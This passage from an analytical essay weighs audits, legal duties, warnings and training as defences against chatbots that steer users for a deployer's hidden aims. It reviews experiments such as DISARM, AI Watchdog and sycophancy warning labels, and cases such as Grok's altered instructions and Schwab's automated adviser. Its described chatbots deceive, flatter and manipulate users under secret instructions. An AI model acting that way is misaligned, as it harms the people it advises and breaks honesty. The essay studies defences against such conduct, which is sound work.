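People may also fail to notice when a mark is missing. Some banks used to show customers a picture they had chosen, so they could recognise the real site. When Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues removed the picture in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), 23 of the 25 participants using their own accounts still typed in their passwords. If people follow an uncertified chatbot just as readily, a dishonest deployer doesn't need to fake the mark.

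Publishing a chatbot's instructions would let people check whether its deployer has told it to steer them. Anthropic publishes the standing instructions for its own Claude apps. The AI company xAI began publishing those for its chatbot, Grok, in May 2025, after Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change. In July, around the time Grok posted antisemitic messages, the published instructions included a line telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

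Few ordinary users will read such documents. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join an invented social network, and 98% missed a clause that took their first-born child as payment. This matters less if journalists and competitors read the instructions and report what they find. Showing users the relevant line can also work. In the intent-disclosure experiment, quoting a campaign chatbot's instructions roughly halved its influence. But a reader can't confirm that the published text is the text in use. Most deployers also publish nothing, and the clinic that sells scans has the least reason to start.

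### Legal duties

A law can penalise deception by every deployer, including those that would never volunteer for an audit. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and regulators can fine companies that break the rule. But labelling the adviser as an AI had no measurable effect on persuasion in the campaign experiment, because nearly everyone already knew they were dealing with one. A dishonest adviser can also comply as easily as an honest one. Article 5 is more relevant because it bans deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Much bad advice, such as recommending a slightly worse fund or an unnecessary scan, would not meet that threshold.

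Professional licensing works more like Spence's education. A doctor has spent years qualifying and can lose her livelihood if she deceives patients. If her licence is worth $500,000 in future income, even a 1% risk of losing it costs her an expected $5,000, far more than a clinic would pay her for recommending one scan. A chatbot has no licence to lose. Since January 2026, California has barred AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional, which at least makes a licence harder to fake. A deployer could put a real licence at stake by making a named doctor answerable for what its chatbot recommends. This might also make people more willing to listen, since people rated the same health advice higher when it seemed to come from a licensed nurse than when it seemed to come from AI.

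A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put the client's interests first. In the United States, it applies to registered investment advisers, including automated ones. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2019) compared American states that did and did not impose such a duty on brokers. They found that it raised customers' returns on annuities, a retirement product, by a quarter of a percentage point a year after allowing for risk. This is rare evidence that a legal duty improves the advice itself. The duty may do less to build trust, because people often don't know who owes it to them. In a 2008 study by the research organisation RAND, investors had trouble telling advisers, who owed the duty, from brokers, who generally did not.

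Advisers can also break the duty without the client noticing. Charles Schwab advertised an automated adviser with no advisory fees and no hidden ones. The adviser kept part of each client's portfolio in cash, which Schwab's own bank lent out at a profit. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that the company's own analysis showed the cash would leave clients with less money under most market conditions. In 2022 Schwab paid $187 million to settle, without admitting or denying the charges. A regulator with access to internal documents found the problem, which a client could not have detected from anything on the screen. The usual way around the duty is to disclose a conflict and get the client's consent, but the research on commissions showed that such disclosures can backfire.

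A company can be liable for misleading customers even if it isn't a fiduciary. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Compensation deters deception only if enough victims notice and complain. Suppose a deployer gains $5 each time it misleads someone, and one victim in 50 proves it. Each successful claim must cost the deployer more than $250 for honesty to be more profitable, even if the victim lost only $20. Courts that award victims no more than their losses will leave many small deceptions profitable.

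A deployer could fill that gap by accepting a larger penalty in advance. Suppose it promises $1,000 to any user who can show that a hidden payment influenced the chatbot's advice. If mistaken rulings cost an honest company one payout per 10,000 users, the promise costs it 10 cents a user. If one user in 20 could prove the case against a dishonest company, that company would pay $50 a user, more than the $30 that trust was worth in the advertising example. The guarantee costs the honest company little because it is honest, which isn't true of a seal or a sentence in the chat. It would work only if an independent body judged the claims and someone could find the payments.

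## Do warnings and training make people discerning or only distrustful?

Unlike audits and penalties, which make the deployer responsible for honesty, warnings and training rely on the user to spot bad advice. They may help her tell good advice from bad, or only make her more distrustful of both. A study can't distinguish these effects unless it tests true messages as well as misleading ones, and most of the studies that do so are about news.

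### Fact-checks, tips and news about fake news

Researchers tested six messages about misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each participant saw one message as a realistic social media post, except the control group, who saw none. Everyone then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims. The table shows the American results as differences from the control group.

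| Message | Fall in belief in false claims | Fall in belief in true claims | Better at telling them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check stressing who made the claim | 0.35 | 0.11 | Yes |
| Fact-check stressing the claim itself | 0.37 | Not significant | Yes |
| Tips on spotting misinformation | 0.14 | Not significant | No |
| Tips on spotting partisan bias | Not significant | 0.10 | No |
| News about the threat of misinformation | 0.14 | 0.13 | No |
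| The same news, with evidence that the threat is limited | 0.27 | 0.13 | No |

The news about misinformation came closest to making people only distrustful, since it lowered belief in true and false claims almost equally. The fact-checks did much better. Even the one that lowered belief in true claims lowered belief in false ones over three times as much. The researchers had designed three of the six messages to avoid making people sceptical of everything, but in almost every comparison these did no better than the usual versions.

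The results in Poland were broadly similar, while in Hong Kong no message had a significant effect. When the researchers surveyed the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared. A single post therefore seems unlikely to make anyone cynical for long, though people who see such posts every day might respond differently.

Even a small loss of belief in true claims can matter, because most of what people read is true. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 stories a reader sees are true, and a warning leads her to reject an extra 5% of the true stories and an extra 10% of the false ones. She would then reject about 48 more true stories and five more false ones.

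Many readers are also somewhat too sceptical before anyone warns them. Pfänder and Altay, in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true news and of news that fact-checkers had found to be false. On a scale from 0 to 1, true news averaged 0.60 and false news 0.36. The gap of 0.24 measures discernment. Ratings were 0.40 too low for true news and 0.36 too high for false news, so people erred slightly more by doubting true stories than by believing false ones.

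The pooled estimates were 1.12 standard deviations for discernment, which is large, and 0.32 for the lean towards scepticism, which is small. With a difference of 1.12, a randomly chosen rating of true news would be higher than one of false news about 79% of the time. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more room to get people to accept true news than to reject false news.

The lean towards scepticism depended heavily on whether the news suited people's politics. It was 0.58 for stories that went against their politics and −0.20, which was not reliably different from zero, for stories that suited them. If people treat advice the same way, a general warning about AI could give them a respectable excuse to ignore the advice they least want to hear, such as "have a doctor look at that mole".

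But these figures may be weak evidence of how people treat chatbots in general, because the participants were asked to judge accuracy, while a chatbot user usually wants to get something done. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, note that people seldom question whether a cooperative speaker is telling the truth unless something prompts them to. In the fund experiment, two-thirds of participants accepted a chatbot's bad recommendation. People who start out that trusting could benefit from becoming stricter, even if news readers would not.

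### Why inoculation seems to do better

Inoculation, also called prebunking, shows people a weakened dose of manipulation so that they can resist it later. In the game *Bad News*, players take the role of a misinformation producer, and afterwards they find tweets that use common misinformation techniques less reliable. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 inoculation experiments with 37,075 participants, which used signal detection theory and found that inoculation improves discernment without making people distrustful in general.

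This finding and the three-country experiment's seem to conflict because the two tested different things. People who read news about the threat of misinformation learn that it is common but not how to recognise it, so they naturally doubt everything a little more. Inoculation often teaches people a specific cue, such as a technique that manipulators use, so they can be more suspicious of only the messages that contain it.

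A cue helps only if it is more common in misleading messages than in honest ones. Suppose a user sees 100 honest messages and 100 misleading ones, and would normally accept 80 of the honest and 40 of the misleading. The table shows what would happen if she learned to reject every message with a certain cue, assuming the cue is equally common in the messages she would otherwise accept and those she would reject. The figures are invented.

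| What she learns to reject | How common it is in honest messages | How common it is in misleading messages | Honest accepted | Misleading accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | – | – | 80 | 40 |
| False deadlines | 5% | 50% | 76 | 20 |
| Emotional language | 40% | 40% | 48 | 24 |

After learning about false deadlines, she accepts half as many misleading messages and rejects only four more honest ones. Learning about emotional language makes her reject 32 more honest messages, because honest writers use it as often as manipulators do. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research that fits this pattern. In five studies with 7,286 participants, inoculation against emotional manipulation made people better at identifying the technique, but it made them better at telling true from false only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy.

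The choice of test messages could also make inoculation look more effective than it is. If the false messages in an experiment use the technique that participants have just learned about and the true ones don't, the lesson will work better there than in everyday life. This matters for chatbots because the persuasion techniques that experiments have found to work include giving many facts and describing rival products briefly, and honest advisers do both.

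The two sets of results also overlap more than they first appear to, because an intervention can make people both more discerning and somewhat stricter about what they believe. In the three-country experiment, both fact-checks improved discernment among Americans, but one of them also reduced belief in true claims.

### Training people to see through advertisements

Consumer researchers have tried to teach persuasion knowledge directly. Sagarin and colleagues (2002) trained participants to look at example advertisements and ask whether each endorser was a real authority or only an actor, and whether the endorser's expertise covered the product. The training made them better at detecting unqualified endorsers in later advertisements.

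A later project found that such training can have a side effect. In its first experiment, 90 students, some of whom had received training on endorsers, saw an advertisement for a set of tools at half price. The endorser was either a well-known home improvement expert or an actor who had starred in a comedy about home improvement. A footnote in small type limited the discount to members of the shop's club, and none of the students were members.

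When the endorser was the actor, trained students were less willing to buy from the shop than untrained ones (2.52 and 3.83 out of 7). But they also averaged fewer correct answers to the two questions about the footnote (0.81 compared with 1.38). The researchers' explanation is that people who find the one trick they are looking for stop looking for others. A chatbot user who has learned to watch for flattery could similarly spot a compliment and then miss that the chatbot has left out the cheaper fund.

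The second experiment, with 297 American adults, added a more general kind of training. It taught that advertisers often face accusations of unethical practices and that reading advertisements carefully and critically is usually enough to expose them. It did not mention endorsers or footnotes. Participants then listed their thoughts about an advertisement that again combined an actor with a restrictive footnote. On average, people with general training mentioned the footnote 0.42 times, compared with 0.24 for people with no training and 0.07 for those trained on endorsers.

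The first experiment gives some evidence that training doesn't hurt honest advertisements. Training on endorsers did not put students off when the endorser was a real expert (4.10 with training and 4.00 without). But that advertisement also had the misleading footnote, so it was honest only about its endorser. General training is the kind most likely to cause blanket suspicion, but the second experiment can't show how it would affect responses to an honest advertisement because it used only the actor.

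General training also led people to rate the advertisement as more manipulative, but they might have rated any advertisement that way after being told to be critical. The footnote result is better evidence of discernment, because people had to notice the membership rule to mention it, whereas they could call the advertisement manipulative without reading it closely. Training that makes people read more carefully should harm honest advisers less than training that only lowers people's opinion of what they read.

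### Warnings during a conversation with a manipulative chatbot

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest protective effect so far. In the study, 488 American adults sought advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half used an ordinary chat window, and the rest used an interface called DISARM.

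After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it put a small tag under each manipulative reply, labeling the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could open a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

In the ordinary chat window, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale in the direction the chatbot argued for. With DISARM, they moved 3.3 points, 78% less. People who used DISARM also trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.51 compared with 5.02 out of 7) and rated its advice as more biased. Only 4.6% of their messages challenged its motives, while 28.4% argued with what it had said, for instance by demanding citations. About 40% showed no resistance.

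Everyone in this experiment talked to the same manipulative chatbot, so the results can't show how DISARM would affect an honest adviser's influence. The notice alone might have made people doubt any chatbot. The tags might also have worked by helping people judge each reply, which would harm an honest adviser much less.

The tags were also more accurate than they could be in practice. Smith and colleagues took them from the chatbot's plan, in which it had to choose a tactic before writing each reply. A real monitoring tool would have only the text. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, they agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. Such a classifier would sometimes mark honest replies as manipulative. If the chatbot that advised the woman to see a doctor about her mole had added "I understand this must be worrying", a tag reading "emotional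 pressure" could have made her close the window.

Distrust may also have spread to AI assistants in general. Both groups trusted them less at the end of the study, after the researchers had revealed the manipulation, than at the start. The belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had used DISARM. Some loss of trust is reasonable after meeting a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. But the study had no group that talked to an honest chatbot, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from the manipulation and how much from spending half an hour answering questions about trust.

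### A watchdog that barks at honest advice too

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested AI Watchdog, a warning system that had to work from the text alone. A cartoon dog beside the chat barks when a separate AI model detects one of five manipulative patterns, such as flattery or favouring a brand. In the study, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. Ten of the chatbot's 28 replies were scripted to contain a manipulative pattern, and the rest were meant to be simply helpful.

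One group had no protection, and the others each had a different version of the Watchdog. The table shows how often people followed the chatbot's suggestion when it came with a manipulative pattern.

| Protection | Steered suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the five patterns beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% |
| Warnings during the chat that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
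| Warnings during the chat that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the warnings that people could dismiss had a statistically significant effect. This is weak evidence that they are the better design, because each group had just 30 people and the two kinds of warning did not differ significantly. People could flag suspicious messages at any time, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one.

The clearest benefit came when the chatbot praised a hotel that had lower ratings and a higher price than its rival. Half of the unprotected group chose that hotel, compared with 13% of people who received warnings they could dismiss. The benefit is harder to judge in other cases, such as when the chatbot was scripted to compliment the user and then make a suggestion. If someone turned the suggestion down because of the compliment, the experiment counted this as successful resistance, even though the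 suggestion may have been good.

This experiment had no separate honest adviser, but the same chatbot came close to being one when it gave ordinary help, and some of those replies led to choices. Poonsiriwong and colleagues do not report how often people followed those suggestions. If the warnings had lowered that rate by 18 percentage points as well, they would have made people contrary rather than discerning.

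The question matters in practice because the dog often gave false alarms. In the group that could dismiss the warnings, it caught an average of about 8.7 of the ten scripted patterns but also barked at about 4.1 of the 18 ordinary replies. According to the script, then, nearly a third of its alerts were false. The script seems to be a fair guide, since two people who checked a sample of the replies each found manipulation in only 2% of the ordinary ones.

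### Labels that lower trust

A general label is much simpler to provide than a watchdog, and legislators in California and New York have considered warning labels for AI systems. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested three labels on 2,610 people. Each person discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. One label stated only that the chatbot was an AI. Another added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the longest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

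The plain AI label had no detectable effect, as in the campaign experiment. The other two labels lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations. If you randomly picked one person who saw either of these labels and one who saw none, the first would trust the chatbot more about 45 times in 100. But neither label clearly changed how right people felt they had been in the conflict, or how willing they were to apologise and make amends.

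Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels can change what people think of a chatbot without reducing its influence. That would be the worst combination for an honest adviser, which would lose trust while a flatterer kept its influence. But the evidence for their conclusion is weaker than the title suggests. The two stronger labels lowered people's sense of being right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, and the margins of error include reductions of up to about 0.2. The labels could therefore have reduced the chatbot's influence by as much as they reduced trust in it.

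Every participant talked to the flattering chatbot, so the study again doesn't show how much the label would reduce trust in an honest one. The label would have been false on a chatbot that was willing to tell people they were wrong, and any loss of trust it caused would have had no benefit.

General warnings have performed poorly in other research too. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed studies relevant to chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients, students and employees, and found that general warnings about errors are among the easiest measures to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial, medical students who saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who did not see it. Spearing and colleagues (2025) found that discrediting AI as a source lowered people's trust in it but did not reduce the influence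 of specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation.

More specific information seems to work better. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments in which people who learned where an AI system tends to fail became better at catching its errors and judging when to rely on it. Like the lesson about false deadlines, this information gives people a reason to check some answers more than others. The approach suits inaccuracy better than dishonesty, because a developer can tell users that its model is bad at arithmetic, but a deployer with a hidden aim won't tell them which of its recommendations to doubt.

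Blanchard and colleagues also point out that nobody has studied whether users read disclaimers, citations and expressions of doubt as signs of good faith or as tactics. If users think a company says "please verify this information" to protect itself, a warning meant to make them careful could make them more suspicious.

### What happens to good advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, included good advice from the start. They gave 400 Americans two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and asked them to estimate the contents of two photographed jars of chickpeas or jelly beans. Participants answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad. The bad advice was inaccurate but not intended to mislead.

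One group received plain advice. The other groups received advice with a reminder to verify it, with the model's low-confidence words highlighted in red or pink, or with the answer implied but never stated. The table shows the results for logic questions where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Aid | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ (discernment) |
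|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Answer implied, not stated | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

With the reminder, people followed less of the wrong advice and, if anything, more of the correct advice, which is what a warning should achieve. Highlighting reduced reliance on wrong advice even more, but reliance on correct advice fell by 14 percentage points, though that could be due to chance. In a study that tested only wrong advice, the reminder would have ranked last of the three.

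No aid, including the reminder, clearly improved people's judgement of when to rely on the AI in the jar task. The reminder's advantage on the logic questions was only just significant (p = 0.04) and may have been due to chance, since the researchers made many comparisons. Bo and colleagues also suspect that people would learn to ignore a permanent reminder.

The jar experiment is also an unusually clear example of people becoming stricter without becoming more discerning. When the AI stated its estimate, participants moved at least slightly towards it 91% of the time if it was good advice and 85% of the time if it was bad. When they had to work out the estimate from the AI's reasoning, the figures fell to 67% and 57%. Their ability to tell good advice from bad (d′) was about 0.3 in both cases. The extra arithmetic put people off good and bad advice alike, probably because it was a nuisance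 rather than because it made them suspicious.

### Crossing honest advisers with warnings

To measure any harm a warning does, researchers would need to test it on honest and manipulative advisers in the same experiment. They could randomly assign people to an honest or a manipulative chatbot, with or without the warning. Both chatbots should run on the same model and write equally well. The honest one would recommend the best product for the user, while the other would have secret instructions to promote a worse one. Participants would then choose a product with real money at stake.

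The next table shows three possible effects of a warning, using invented figures. The last two columns use the earlier model, in which a user gains 1 by following good advice and loses 3 by following bad advice.

| Result | Honest advice followed | Manipulative advice followed | d′ | Average result if 90% of advice is honest | Average result if 50% is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | 0.54 | −0.50 |
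| People become stricter | 67% | 44% | 0.59 | 0.47 | −0.33 |
| People become more discerning | 78% | 40% | 1.03 | 0.58 | −0.21 |
| People become distrustful and less discerning | 50% | 40% | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.35 |

The warnings in the last two rows both reduce the manipulative chatbot's success from 60% to 40%, so an experiment with only that chatbot couldn't distinguish them. Yet if 90% of advice is honest, one leaves users slightly better off than no warning, while the other removes more than a third of what they gain from advice. In the second row, the warning reduces the manipulative chatbot's success by 16 percentage points and the honest one's by only 13. That looks like a small gain in discernment, but people have only become stricter, which is why researchers should also calculate d′.

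Such experiments may be rare partly because they need many more people. Suppose a warning reduces the share who follow manipulative advice from 60% to 45%, and the share who follow honest advice from 80% to 75%. If each person makes one decision, researchers would need about 170 people in each of two groups to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the first drop. They would need about 650 in each of four groups, or 2,600 in all, to have the same chance of detecting that the two drops differ. Asking each person to make several decisions would reduce that number.

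Greubel and colleagues' fund experiment already had much of this structure, since it varied both the chatbot's recommendation and the disclosure. But a chatbot that promotes a randomly chosen fund isn't an honest adviser, even when it promotes the better one. It has to argue for that fund without having compared the two for the customer, so its good advice may also sound different from an honest adviser's.

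The full experiment should test warnings as people would encounter them in ordinary use. If a tool like the Watchdog provides the warnings, it must also monitor the honest chatbot, and participants should see any false alarms. Participants should be free to leave the chat and use a search engine instead, because a warning may do most of its damage by driving people away before they read any advice. A week or two later, the researchers could offer everyone a new, honest chatbot without a warning. If people who had seen the earlier warning were less willing than other participants to use this chatbot or follow its advice, their distrust would have spread to an honest chatbot they had not been warned about.
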